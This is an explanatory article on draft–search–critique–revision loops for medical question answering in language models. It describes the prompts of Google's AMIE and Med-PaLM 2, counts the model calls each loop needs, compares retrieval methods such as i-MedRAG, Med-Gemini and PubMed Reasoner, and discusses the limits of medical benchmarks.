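# Self-Critique and Revision Loops for Clinical Question Answering in Language Models

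## Clinical questions, language models and the idea of a second look

In a self-critique and revision loop, a large language model writes a draft answer. The same model or another one then writes a critique of what is right, wrong or missing in the draft, and the model uses the critique to write a revision. Researchers first built such loops for tasks like programming and dialogue. The loops are appealing in medicine because a fluent answer with one wrong dose can do harm, and because so many people now put medical questions to chatbots. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT.

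### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until a stop marker comes up. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

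P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model picks each token based only on the text before it, so once it has written a wrong diagnosis, the rest of the answer tends to build on it. The model usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can also get different answers on different runs.

The prompt is all the text given to the model, including instructions, the question and any documents. A model call is one run from prompt to finished output. Calls share no memory, so a program that requests a critique has to include the draft in a new prompt. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) prints a prompt for each of the two calls. The first gives the model the role of a board-certified physician and requests step-by-step reasoning and a letter from A to D. The second contains the question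 and the earlier reasoning and letter, makes the model a critical reviewer, and allows it either to state that the answer is satisfactory or to give new reasoning with a new letter. Both calls use the same model, and no new medical information is added. This is unaided self-critique, and whether it improves answers is disputed.

Asking a model to reason step by step is called chain-of-thought prompting. Berger, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, trace its rise to the discovery that adding "Let's think step by step" could raise scores on reasoning tasks. The model's final answer then depends partly on the steps it has written. Developers have since built the technique into training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach its reasoning models to produce a long chain of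 thought before they reply, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A single call to such a model may therefore already include some criticism and revision, so a loop that helped an older model may help a current one less.

Self-consistency uses extra model calls without any critique: the program samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) used it with Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 on a test of 500 research questions. Accuracy rose from 79.8% with one run to 81.8% with eleven, a gain of ten correct answers for eleven times the calls. Any loop that also multiplies calls ought to be more accurate than a vote that uses the same number of calls.

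Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds information to the prompt before the model answers, using a search engine to find documents that match the question. The basic form uses one search and gives one answer. Medical question answering used retrieval before today's chatbots existed. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) released exam questions together with 18 English medical textbooks, cut into 231,581 paragraphs. Two physicians checked 100 of the questions and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 of them. Yet the best system of the time, which combined a search engine with a reading model, scored 36.7%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The team attributed much of the poor performance to the search component, which could not use the result of one search to direct the next. Searching with a draft answer is one way around this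 problem, because the draft can name diseases and drugs that the question only implies.

### Four kinds of question and the tests for them

Exam items come with a list of options, one of which is correct. Jin and colleagues released the MedQA test in 2020. Its English part has 12,723 items from real and mock versions of the US medical licensing examination, of which 1,273 serve as the test set. A typical item describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination, white cells in the urine and a negative culture, and offers four possible causes; the answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. *MedMCQA* (2022) describes about 194,000 questions from Indian entrance examinations for medical training, across 21 subjects. Researchers usually score models on its 4,183 validation items because, as *Enhancing Retrieval Augmentation via Adversarial Collaboration* (2025) explains, the test answers are not public.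 *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) notes that MedMCQA items more often test knowledge, while MedQA items more often test problem-solving. A search should therefore help more with MedMCQA.

HeadQA comes from Spanish examinations for specialist training in health professions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical tests, used 12,800 English-language items from HeadQA's second version. Published experiments can use much smaller samples, such as the 244 HeadQA questions used by Zhan and colleagues.

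*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) collects research questions that can be answered yes, no or maybe. The questions come from article titles, such as one asking whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. Experts labelled 1,000 items, 500 of which are for testing. The model receives the title and the abstract without its conclusion. In the statin example, the abstract gives atrial fibrillation rates of 16% with the drug and 33% without, and the correct answer is yes. Each label reflects the results of only one paper, so a system that searched more widely could find better trials with the opposite result, revise its answer for good reason and be marked wrong.

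The standard form of PubMedQA also requires little searching, because the prompt already contains the evidence. Some researchers therefore use a variant, PubMedQA*, which *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes. This variant omits the abstract, so the system has to find evidence itself. If the search returns the original article with its conclusion, the task becomes much easier than its makers intended.

Open questions from patients and doctors have no answer options to choose from. Singhal and colleagues tested Med-PaLM 2 on 1,066 consumer questions and, in a pilot study, on questions that specialists had sent to a hospital consultation service, where a team of physicians would normally write a report. The best-known test with open questions is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, averaging 2.6 turns each, and more than 48,000 grading criteria, according to *Beyond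 Single-Turn* (2025). Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model, originally GPT-4.1, does the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's judgements matched those of doctors about as well as doctors matched each other.

A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers the work of clinicians in 525 tasks. *MDIA* (2026) gives the scoring rule. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the score for a task is

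score = points earned ÷ total positive points available

averaged over the tasks, with limits at 0 and 1. Partial credit suits the study of revision better than a single letter does, because a revised answer can keep its diagnosis and gain a missing warning. It also creates a temptation to pad, since a longer answer can collect more positive points. The score tracker LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* treats a version with an adjustment for length as the comparable one.

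Case vignettes describe a patient and call for a diagnosis, a plan or both. The *Medmarks* suite includes several such tests: MedCaseReasoning, with 500 diagnostic cases from published case reports; MedR-Bench, with 1,453 cases that include treatment planning for rare diseases; and AgentClinic, with 107 simulated consultations in which the model must ask for the facts. Grading is harder here than on an exam because a response can combine a correct diagnosis with an unsafe plan, and two competent doctors may choose different plans.

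### What the scores can and cannot carry

PubMedQA's human score of 78.0%, often used as a reference point, is easy to misread because it comes from one medical student who worked without the article's conclusion. A second student, who could see the conclusion, scored 90.4%. Jin and colleagues made the official labels from both students' answers, with discussion wherever they differed, and treat the single-person scores as lower bounds on human performance. Answering "yes" to every question scores 55.2%.

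The number of wrong labels is less certain. Singhal and colleagues attribute most remaining errors of strong models on PubMedQA to label noise, citing the 78%. The makers of the test estimate an error rate as low as 1%, which is half the product of the two students' error rates (0.5 × 0.22 × 0.096). That estimate assumes that the students erred independently and that their discussions always ended at the right answer, so the true rate is probably higher. But the 78% is weak evidence of bad labels, because it mainly measures how hard the questions are when the conclusion is hidden.

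Exam questions can also be defective. A practising physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found MedQA items that depend on a missing photograph or electrocardiogram, and a MedMCQA item on the concentration of an eye drug that lists four numbers without units. The review gives examples but no rate of defective items. Critique cannot supply the missing information, so if a model changes its answer to such an item, chance determines whether the change counts as a correction or a new error.

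Test questions also leak into training text. Singhal and colleagues searched the training corpus of Med-PaLM 2's base model and found long overlaps for 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions and 893 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions. On MedMCQA, Med-PaLM 2 scored 4.6 points higher on the overlapping questions than on the rest. They could not run the same check on GPT-4 because its training data are private.

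A gain of one or two points from a revision loop can also easily be sampling error. Med-PaLM 2's score of 81.8% on PubMedQA has a 95% confidence interval of 78.1% to 85.1%. On MedQA, which has more questions, its best score of 86.5% has an interval of 84.5% to 88.3%. With 244 questions, a score near 90% has a margin of almost four points either way. Comparing scores before and after revision on the same questions is more precise, since only the answers that changed affect the difference.

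### Where the models of 2026 stand

Warner and colleagues describe the older suite around MedQA as mostly saturated, meaning that leading models have so little room to improve that the tests barely separate them. The models they ran, many of them small, averaged 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on their tests with checkable answers and GPT-5.2 ranked first on the open-ended ones, though newer models have since appeared.

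HealthBench leaves more room for improvement, and scores on it have risen quickly. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o, the 2024 model used in many published experiments with loops, scores 32.0, compared with 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 in thinking mode. On the subset of hard conversations, GPT-4o scores 0.0 and GPT-5 scores 46.2. Gains from using a loop with GPT-4o on open questions may not carry over to models that start with much higher scores.

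The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the launch results for HealthBench Professional. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, lists length-adjusted scores from September 2026 for the same benchmark.

| Who or what answered | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 | The Decoder |
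| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | Vellum |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | Vellum |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | Vellum |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | Vellum |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is provisional. OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results on September 22, 2026 because the earlier runs were misconfigured. Test software can also distort scores in other ways. *MDIA* reports that OpenAI's reference code passes only the last user message to the model, although 115 of the 525 tasks contain an earlier user message that the grading criteria take into account.

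The two GPT-5.4 rows are the most relevant to the study of loops. The same model scored almost eleven points higher inside the product than on its own, about the same as the gap between it and the models released months later. The comparison does not show which part of the product caused the gain.

### Where the loop came from

The general-purpose forerunners date from 2022 and 2023. In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, with no further training. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, but almost none in mathematics. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model writes a note on what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the note goes into the prompt for the next one. Reflexion was built for tasks with an outside signal of failure, such as a program failing its tests, and clinical questions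 seldom come with such a signal.

RARR, by Gao and colleagues, is closer to the medical loop. It generates search queries from a finished passage, compares the passage with the search results, and edits only where the two disagree. In Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model writes questions to check its draft. In the stronger variants, it answers them without seeing the draft, which makes it less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes. Asai and colleagues trained Self-RAG to produce special markers as it writes, which indicate whether to search, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, and whether that passage supports the sentence just written.

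The clinical loop combines these ideas in four steps, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 and its diagnostic system AMIE use different versions of it. First, the model drafts an answer. Second, it turns the draft into search queries, and a search engine returns documents such as guidelines or research abstracts. The third step is evidence-based critique, in which a critic, which may be the same model with a different prompt, compares the draft with the documents and notes what they support, what they contradict and what the draft leaves out. Fourth, the model writes a revision from the question, draft, documents and critique, and the program either returns that answer or starts another round.

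## The whole loop, step by step, in two published systems

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that Google trained to hold diagnostic conversations. In three studies of written specialist cases, it ran the full loop of draft, search, critique and revision. Med-PaLM 2 used a related procedure, chain of retrieval, which also begins with a draft and searches the web but has no written critique.

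*Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) tested AMIE on the written test reports of 204 patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care* (Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) used 50 synthetic breast cancer cases, and *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) used 100 written eye cases. AMIE ran on Google's PaLM 2 in the first two studies and on its successor, Gemini, in the eye study.

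None of the teams trained the model further for the specialty. In *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation*, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) explain that such training might be too difficult in many specialist fields. The loop substitutes for this training by using search to bring in specialist knowledge while the model is answering. The oncology and ophthalmology papers print their prompts in full, while the cardiology paper only describes the same steps.

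### The draft

In the eye study, the first prompt gives the model the role of an experienced ophthalmologist, along with the case text and questions about the possible diagnoses, the most likely one and the next steps. The answer must follow a fixed form. The model first lists the positive and negative findings, the medications, and the social, medical and family history, writing "None" where there is nothing to report. It then lists at least five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with arguments for and against. Finally, it gives the most likely diagnosis and the investigations to order, including what to do if each result is normal or abnormal.

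Each diagnosis also gets a confidence score, and "uncertain" counts as one of the options. The model gives every option i a raw score sᵢ between 0 and 1, then divides it by the total for all k options:

cᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

The confidence scores therefore add up to 1. The model writes them as part of its answer, and no step in the loop checks whether diagnoses with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

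The oncology form has six headings: case summary, neoadjuvant therapy (treatment before surgery), surgery, adjuvant therapy (treatment after surgery), genetic testing and psychosocial support. In cardiology, AMIE completed the same assessment form as the human cardiologists, with questions on referral, diagnosis, management and missing information.

The eye and breast cancer drafts are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples. The cardiology draft is few-shot, and its prompt includes the cases of four other patients with example answers written by a specialist.

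### The searches

In the eye study, the second call receives the draft and returns at least five search terms that could help reach the final diagnosis. The prompt labels the draft as patient information and does not include the original case text. Any finding the model left out of its draft therefore cannot influence the search terms.

The program sends the terms to Google Search. It also searches for every diagnosis in the draft, so a draft with five diagnoses leads to at least ten searches.

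Palepu and colleagues fixed the search topics in advance. For each of the five headings after the case summary, they prompt AMIE to find the relevant guidelines for a patient with a given summary, probably the one at the top of the draft. AMIE writes a query, searches the web and summarises the results. The critic then uses the five guideline summaries. The searches cover every part of the plan but do not depend on the treatments in the draft, so if the draft recommends an unsuitable drug, they may return nothing about it.

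### The critique

The critic in both studies is AMIE itself with a different prompt. The ophthalmology prompt contains the case text, the draft and the results of both groups of searches, and presents the draft as another ophthalmologist's work. The model has to explain why it agrees or disagrees with each diagnosis, judge whether the plan suits the diagnosis, and note inaccuracies. It returns its critique under the headings Good, Bad and Summary.

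The oncology critique uses the same headings. Its prompt contains the case, the five guideline summaries and the draft, which it attributes to another specialist. The model describes the good parts of the plan, then the bad parts, including all clinically relevant mistakes, and gives reasons for both.

Neither prompt requires the critic to link its criticisms to search results. The ophthalmology prompt tells the model to use both the search results and its own knowledge, while the oncology prompt supplies the guidelines without explicitly telling the model to compare the plan with them. The critique can therefore mix criticisms based on the evidence with criticisms based only on the model's own knowledge. Neither the model in the next call nor a human reader can easily tell them apart, so an unsupported criticism can pass through the loop unnoticed.

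The prompts may also encourage criticism of good drafts. The ophthalmology prompt calls for as many suggestions as the model can list, and the oncology prompt calls for a detailed account of what is bad. AMIE's critic could leave the Bad heading empty, but neither prompt mentions the option of finding no faults. The reviewer prompt by Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly let the model call the answer satisfactory.

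### The revision

In the last call of the eye study, the model receives the case, the draft and the critique, which the prompt calls a second opinion. It must keep the original format and use its own judgement. It may change the diagnoses or their order only where the critique and the draft disagree.

The oncology revision prompt repeats the drafting instructions but, as printed, has no place for the case text, so the model's only information about the patient during revision comes from the draft and the critique. The prompt presents the draft as the model's own first answer and the critique as feedback from an expert clinician, then tells the model to write an improved version. This wording gives the critique more authority than the draft, although the same model wrote both. The prompt also lacks the ophthalmology prompt's limit on changes. Either difference could affect how often the model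 changes a correct answer to a wrong one, but neither team compared different wordings.

Neither revision prompt includes the search results. Sevgi and colleagues say the revision uses both the search findings and the critique, but their printed prompt has a place only for the critique. The evidence therefore reaches the final answer only through the critique. If the critic misreads a guideline, the revising call has no copy of the guideline to check.

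In pseudocode, with `model` for a model call and `search` for a web search, the ophthalmology loop is:

```
draft     = model(case, questions)
queries   = model(draft)                  # at least five
results_q = search(each query)
results_d = search(each diagnosis in draft)
critique  = model(case, draft, results_q, results_d)
answer    = model(case, draft, critique)
return answer
```

### One case through the loop

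Sevgi and colleagues publish the text of a case of iris melanoma, a cancer of the coloured part of the eye, and AMIE's final answer, but not the draft, queries or critique. Only those three steps are invented below, to show how the prompts work.

A 51-year-old man with no symptoms comes for a routine eye examination. His vision is 20/20 in both eyes and his eye pressure is normal. The left iris has a dark, raised, irregular lesion 4 mm across. It has displaced the pupil and turned the dark back layer of the iris outward at the pupil's edge. The lesion also extends into the angle, the drainage area between the iris and the cornea.

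**Draft (invented).** The model lists these findings and scores five diagnoses and the "uncertain" option. The raw scores add up to 1.6, so the model divides each one by 1.6.

| Option | Raw score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iris melanoma | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Iris nevus (a benign mole) | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Iris cyst | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Metastasis from another cancer | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Foreign body | 0.1 | 0.06 |
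| Uncertain | 0.2 | 0.13 |

The draft's plan is to photograph the lesion, examine it again in three months and order an ultrasound scan if it has grown.

**Queries (invented).** The model returns five search terms:

- pigmented iris lesion extending into angle
- iris melanoma versus nevus
- ultrasound for suspected iris melanoma
- iris melanoma referral
- iris melanoma treatment

The program runs these searches and five more for the named diagnoses. Suppose the results describe growth into the angle as a warning sign and recommend prompt assessment by a specialist.

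**Critique (invented).** Under Good, the critique lists ranking melanoma first, because the lesion is irregular and has grown into the angle, and keeping nevus as the main alternative. Under Bad, it lists the foreign-body diagnosis, since the case includes no injury, and the three-month wait for a suspected cancer. The summary recommends keeping the order of the leading diagnoses, referring the patient now and doing the ultrasound promptly.

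**Revision (published).** AMIE's final answer lists iris melanoma first and iris nevus second. It recommends urgent referral to an eye cancer specialist and an urgent high-resolution ultrasound of the front of the eye. It also proposes photographs, a check for cancer elsewhere and close follow-up. The plan for a small lesion is to remove it and examine the tissue, while the options for a large one are radiotherapy or removal of the eye.

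The published diagnosis matches the reference answer, but the final text has flaws that the loop did not remove. It lists "pigmented epithelial cyst" and "iris cyst" as separate diagnoses, with identical arguments against each. It keeps the foreign body on the list while noting that the patient has had no injury. It omits melanocytoma, a benign dark tumour that the case's author includes among the alternatives. It also lacks the confidence scores and "uncertain" option that the draft prompt requires, although the revision prompt includes an instruction to keep the format.

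The missing melanocytoma suggests a weakness in the search design. The system searches by name only for diagnoses already in the draft, so a new diagnosis has to come from the general queries or the critic's own knowledge. Without the intermediate outputs, we cannot tell whether the search failed to find melanocytoma or a later step left it out.

### Med-PaLM 2's chain of retrieval

Singhal and colleagues designed chain of retrieval for the 20 hospital consultation questions in their pilot study. The model first writes a zero-shot answer. In a second call it splits the answer into claims, and in a third it writes search queries for them. Google Search returns relevant studies and websites, and the model summarises each document in a separate call. In the last call, the model receives the question and all the summaries and writes the final answer.

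```
draft     = model(question)
claims    = model(draft)
queries   = model(claims)
documents = search(each query)
for each document:
    summary = model(document)
answer    = model(question, all summaries)
return answer
```

The eye case illustrates how chain of retrieval differs from AMIE. Suppose a draft contains the claim that melanomas extend into the angle more often than nevi do. Chain of retrieval would search for evidence about that claim and summarise the documents it found. The final call would then answer the original question from the summaries. AMIE's critic would instead assess whether melanoma fits this patient, and the revising call would edit the existing answer.

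Singhal and colleagues describe the procedure as generating and verifying answers. The system searches for evidence about each claim in the draft, but none of the six steps records whether the documents support or contradict it. The procedure therefore produces no support score, and a reader cannot see which parts of the draft the search confirmed.

The prompt for the last call omits the draft, because Singhal and colleagues found that the model otherwise anchored on it. The draft only guides the search. A wrong claim in the draft therefore cannot pass directly into the final answer, though the model may make the same mistake again from memory. If the search finds nothing about a correct statement in the draft, that statement will also be missing from the answer unless the model produces it again.

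### Counting the model calls

The ophthalmology loop uses four model calls to write the draft, the search queries, the critique and the revision. The program pastes the search results straight into the critique prompt, so more documents make that prompt longer but do not add calls.

Chain of retrieval needs four calls plus one for each document. If D is the number of documents, the total is

calls = 4 + D

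This count assumes that a single call writes the queries for all the claims. If the draft contains C claims and the program keeps r different documents for each, D equals C × r. Six claims with three documents each would require 22 calls.

For oncology, if one call per topic both writes the search query and summarises the results, the total is eight calls: one draft, five searches, one critique and one revision. If those two steps take separate calls, the total is 13.

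| Procedure | Formula | Calls with 10 documents | Calls with 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, ophthalmology | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AMIE, oncology | 8, or 13 with separate summaries | 8 or 13 | 8 or 13 |
| Chain of retrieval | 4 + D | 14 | 34 |

The number of calls only roughly indicates how much computation and time a system needs, since AMIE's single critique call may have to process a very long prompt. Chain of retrieval can also summarise its documents in parallel, so 30 documents need not take three times as long as ten.

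Summarising each document separately made more sense when models could accept only short prompts. Singhal and colleagues note that some newer models accept millions of tokens. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) describe a later version of AMIE for managing patients over several visits. It uses long prompts to ground the model's reasoning in authoritative clinical knowledge.

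### Why the steps look as they do

A draft with a fixed form is easier for a program to use than free text. The ophthalmology program can take the diagnoses from the draft and search for each one, and the critic can go through the same list. Free text needs an extra step, so chain of retrieval uses a separate call to split the draft into claims. But free text suits a wider range of questions, including those not about a diagnosis or treatment plan.

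A form can also add unnecessary material. The ophthalmology prompts require at least five diagnoses, all necessary investigations and as many criticisms as possible. Ophthalmologists who used the answers found the lists too long. The prompts are a plausible cause, though Sevgi and colleagues did not test a shorter form.

AMIE's critic reviews the whole answer in one call. A program could use a separate critic for each of the five oncology topics, which would raise the total from eight calls to 12. Each critic could then check the answer against a single guideline summary, but it might miss a conflict between topics, such as chemotherapy planned both before and after surgery without a clear reason. The program's designer would also have to decide how the revising call should handle conflicting critiques.

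Med-PaLM 2 has another procedure, ensemble refinement, that uses several drafts instead of several critics. The model writes 11 answers with explanations, then writes a refined answer based on all 11. It runs this second stage 33 times, and the most common refined answer becomes the final one. The procedure takes 44 calls and includes no search or written critique. Singhal and colleagues used it only on multiple-choice questions because of the computation it requires.

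**Number of rounds.** All three AMIE studies used one round. If the ophthalmology loop ran a new search in every round, R rounds would take 1 + 3R calls, or ten for three rounds. Reusing the first search results would reduce this to 2 + 2R calls, or eight for three rounds, but the critic would then judge a new diagnosis with documents collected for the old ones. None of the three papers reports a test of a second round.

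There is little direct evidence for choosing the loop over a simpler method. O'Sullivan and colleagues tried combinations of worked examples, search, summarised test results and self-critique on five patient cases. One specialist reviewed the answers and preferred the combination of worked examples, search and self-critique. Five cases and one reviewer are too few to show how much each part contributed.

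Palepu and colleagues compared four methods on all 50 of their breast cancer cases: a zero-shot answer, a few-shot answer, a single answer with search results in the prompt, and the full loop. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the answers on the criteria that the specialists later used, without access to the correct answers. The loop received higher grades on most criteria, so the team chose it for the main study.

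This comparison is more useful than the cardiology one because it includes search without critique. But its grader, Gemini, was unreliable on important points. Gemini rated the loop's advice on treatment before surgery favourably in 98% of cases, while the specialists did so in 78%. For advice on radiotherapy after surgery, the figures were 46% for Gemini and 90% for the specialists. The team also chose the method on the same 50 cases it used for the final evaluation, which may have made the method look slightly better than it would on new cases.

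Sevgi and colleagues adopted the loop from these earlier studies and did not report an ablation. In all three papers, the main evaluation by doctors tested only the complete loop, so it cannot separate the benefit of the critique from that of the search.

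## Turning a draft into searches, and what the searches bring back

AMIE and Med-PaLM 2 write their search queries from a draft. Other systems write them from the question, from the results of an earlier search or from a disagreement between answers. PubMed Reasoner, a system from 2026, criticises and rewrites its query before it writes any answer. These choices affect every later step, because a critic can compare a draft only with documents the search found.

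### How a search engine matches a query

Lexical search ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The standard method is BM25. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Medical researchers often use MedCPT, a dense retriever trained on search logs from PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature.

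Some programs combine the two. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, merged a lexical and a dense ranking with a method called reciprocal-rank fusion. If a passage d has rank r₁ in one list and r₂ in the other, its combined score is

score(d) = 1 ÷ (60 + r₁) + 1 ÷ (60 + r₂)

A passage that ranks third in both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than a passage that ranks first in one and tenth in the other (0.0307). A second neural network then reordered the top 20 passages, and the best five went into the prompt.

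None of these methods infers what a case implies. If a question describes a drug's side effect but does not name the drug, the passage that explains the drug may rank low because it has little in common with the question.

### Queries from the question, the draft and its claims

Plain RAG uses the question itself as the search query. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check the results. The top passage was irrelevant for 63% of patients' questions and for 82% of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The researchers attribute the difference to the long histories and symptom lists in exam cases, which obscure the few details that matter.

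They then tried using the model's first answer as the query. The model reasons through the question step by step, and the retriever receives only that reasoning, because adding the question often exceeded the retriever's length limit. The reasoning leaves out incidental details from a long case and adds medical terms missing from a short question.

On MedQA, the share of relevant passages rose from 13% to 32%. These figures are rough because a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the experts' labels judged relevance, and in testing only 59% of the passages it accepted were relevant. The effect on accuracy depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.2% without a search, 66.0% with 16 passages retrieved using the question, and 73.4% with 16 retrieved using its draft. GPT-4o scored 92.2% without a search, and neither kind of query improved on that.

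If the draft used for a search contains the wrong diagnosis, it directs the search towards that diagnosis, and the results may seem to confirm it.

Med-PaLM 2's chain of retrieval uses short, specific queries based on individual claims in the draft, so it cannot search for a dangerous drug interaction that the draft fails to mention. AMIE's fixed list of oncology topics offers some protection against such omissions, at least for the topics on the list.

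A program can also search first, write an answer and then search again only for what lacks support. Zhang, Liu and Murai (2026), in *PubMed Reasoner*, built such a system to compare with their own. They prompt the model to look for important claims without direct support, parts of the question that the sources do not address, and sources that are too general. The model then writes one new PubMed query to fill the gaps, with the earlier queries in the prompt so that it does not repeat them. However, if the model wrongly accepts a source as support for a claim, that claim may never get a second search.

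### Follow-up questions

Some questions need several facts in sequence. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*, designed i-MedRAG for these. The model writes a few queries, answers each one using the documents found for it, and uses those answers to decide what to look up next. With m rounds and n queries per round, the procedure is:

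```
history = empty list
repeat m times:
    queries = model(question, history)       # n queries
    for each query:
        documents = search(query)
        reply     = model(query, documents)
        add query and reply to history
answer = model(question, history)
```

For m rounds with n queries each, this takes m × (n + 1) + 1 model calls, or nine for four rounds with one query each. The history keeps the replies but not the documents. This saves space in the prompt, but the final call, like AMIE's revision step, does not include the evidence.

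One MedQA question describes a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after chemotherapy. It asks how the drug responsible acts against the cancer. Without a search, GPT-3.5 incorrectly chose the generation of free radicals. With one search, it gave no answer because neither the question nor the retrieved documents named the drug.

In an example from i-MedRAG, the model first asked how chemotherapy drugs for the patient's cancer work, but the documents did not explain it. It then asked about the drugs' side effects and got a list that did not include hearing loss. The third query asked which of the drugs can cause hearing loss, and the reply was cisplatin. The fourth asked how cisplatin works, and the reply was that it forms cross-links in DNA, which was the correct option.

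The gains were larger on MedQA than on MMLU-Med, a set of six medical subjects from a general knowledge test.

| Model | Test | No search | One search | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MedQA | 65.04% | 66.61% | 69.68% |
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU-Med | 72.91% | 75.48% | 75.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 64.73% | 66.54% | 73.61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Med | 77.23% | 78.05% | 78.42% |

The paper's text gives 75.02% for Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, but the relative gain printed beside that figure matches 73.61%. More rounds generally helped on MedQA. On MMLU-Med, accuracy levelled off or began to fall after one or two rounds, probably because most of its questions need only one fact.

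Xiong and colleagues also list a self-consistency score of 61.30% for GPT-3.5 on MedQA. That figure comes from earlier work and is lower than their own single-answer result, so it does not show how i-MedRAG would compare with a vote that used the same number of model calls.

### Searching only when answers disagree

A model that already knows the answer may gain nothing from a search. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, therefore made searching conditional in Med-Gemini, a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra with further medical training. The model answers the same question several times, and the program measures how much the answers disagree. If pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i, the measure is the Shannon entropy:

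H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the model answers ten times. If nine answers agree, H is 0.47. If they split five, three and two, H is 1.49. The maximum with four options is 2. If H is below a set threshold, the program returns the most common answer. If H is above it, the program gives the model the conflicting answers, and the model writes three search queries that could resolve the conflict. The program adds the results to the prompt, and the next round begins with a new set of answers.

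Saab and colleagues also trained the model to use search results. The model answered MedQA training questions with and without them. The team discarded reasoning that led to a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest and repeated the process. This training added 3.2 points to its MedQA accuracy. Up to four rounds of search per question then raised accuracy from 87.2% to 91.1%, about 50 more correct answers out of 1,273. On difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one round of search raised the share of cases in which the model's ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis by 4.0 points, to 72.3%.

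Each round adds new samples as well as new documents, so the documents may not explain the whole MedQA gain. A fairer test would repeat the sampling without the search.

Disagreement is also an imperfect sign that a search will help. A model that makes the same mistake every time has an entropy of zero and never searches. And a defective question can cause disagreement that no document can resolve. Saab and colleagues had at least three US physicians relabel each MedQA test question, and estimated that 7.4% were unfit for use because of missing information, wrong labels or ambiguity. Med-Gemini's entropy tended to be higher on these questions.

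### PubMed Reasoner: criticising the query before there is an answer

In the loops described so far, a bad first query may go unnoticed until the model has written an answer from its results. PubMed Reasoner examines the query before writing an answer. It relies on Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a controlled list of terms that PubMed uses to index articles. A PubMed query can combine these terms with AND, which narrows the search, and OR, which widens it.

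The model, GPT-4o in one version and Gemini 2.5 in another, proposes a broad list of MeSH terms with a reason for each. It selects the most promising ones and combines them into a query. The program sends the query to PubMed and collects titles and abstracts. The model then checks each term for three things:

- **Coverage:** whether the term's concept appears in the titles and abstracts.
- **Alignment:** whether the articles associated with the term are relevant to the question.
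- **Redundancy:** whether the term overlaps with others in the query.

Each check produces a yes or no and a reason. The model uses these to write a new query, adding, dropping or merging terms. A rule-based program then corrects the brackets and operators. The cycle repeats until the results stop improving or it reaches a limit.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether children who lack sleep are at higher risk of obesity. The first query is "Sleep AND Obesity AND Children". The critique is that "Sleep" brings in articles on other topics and "Obesity" alone covers too little. The rewritten query combines child or adolescent, sleep deprivation, and obesity or overweight.

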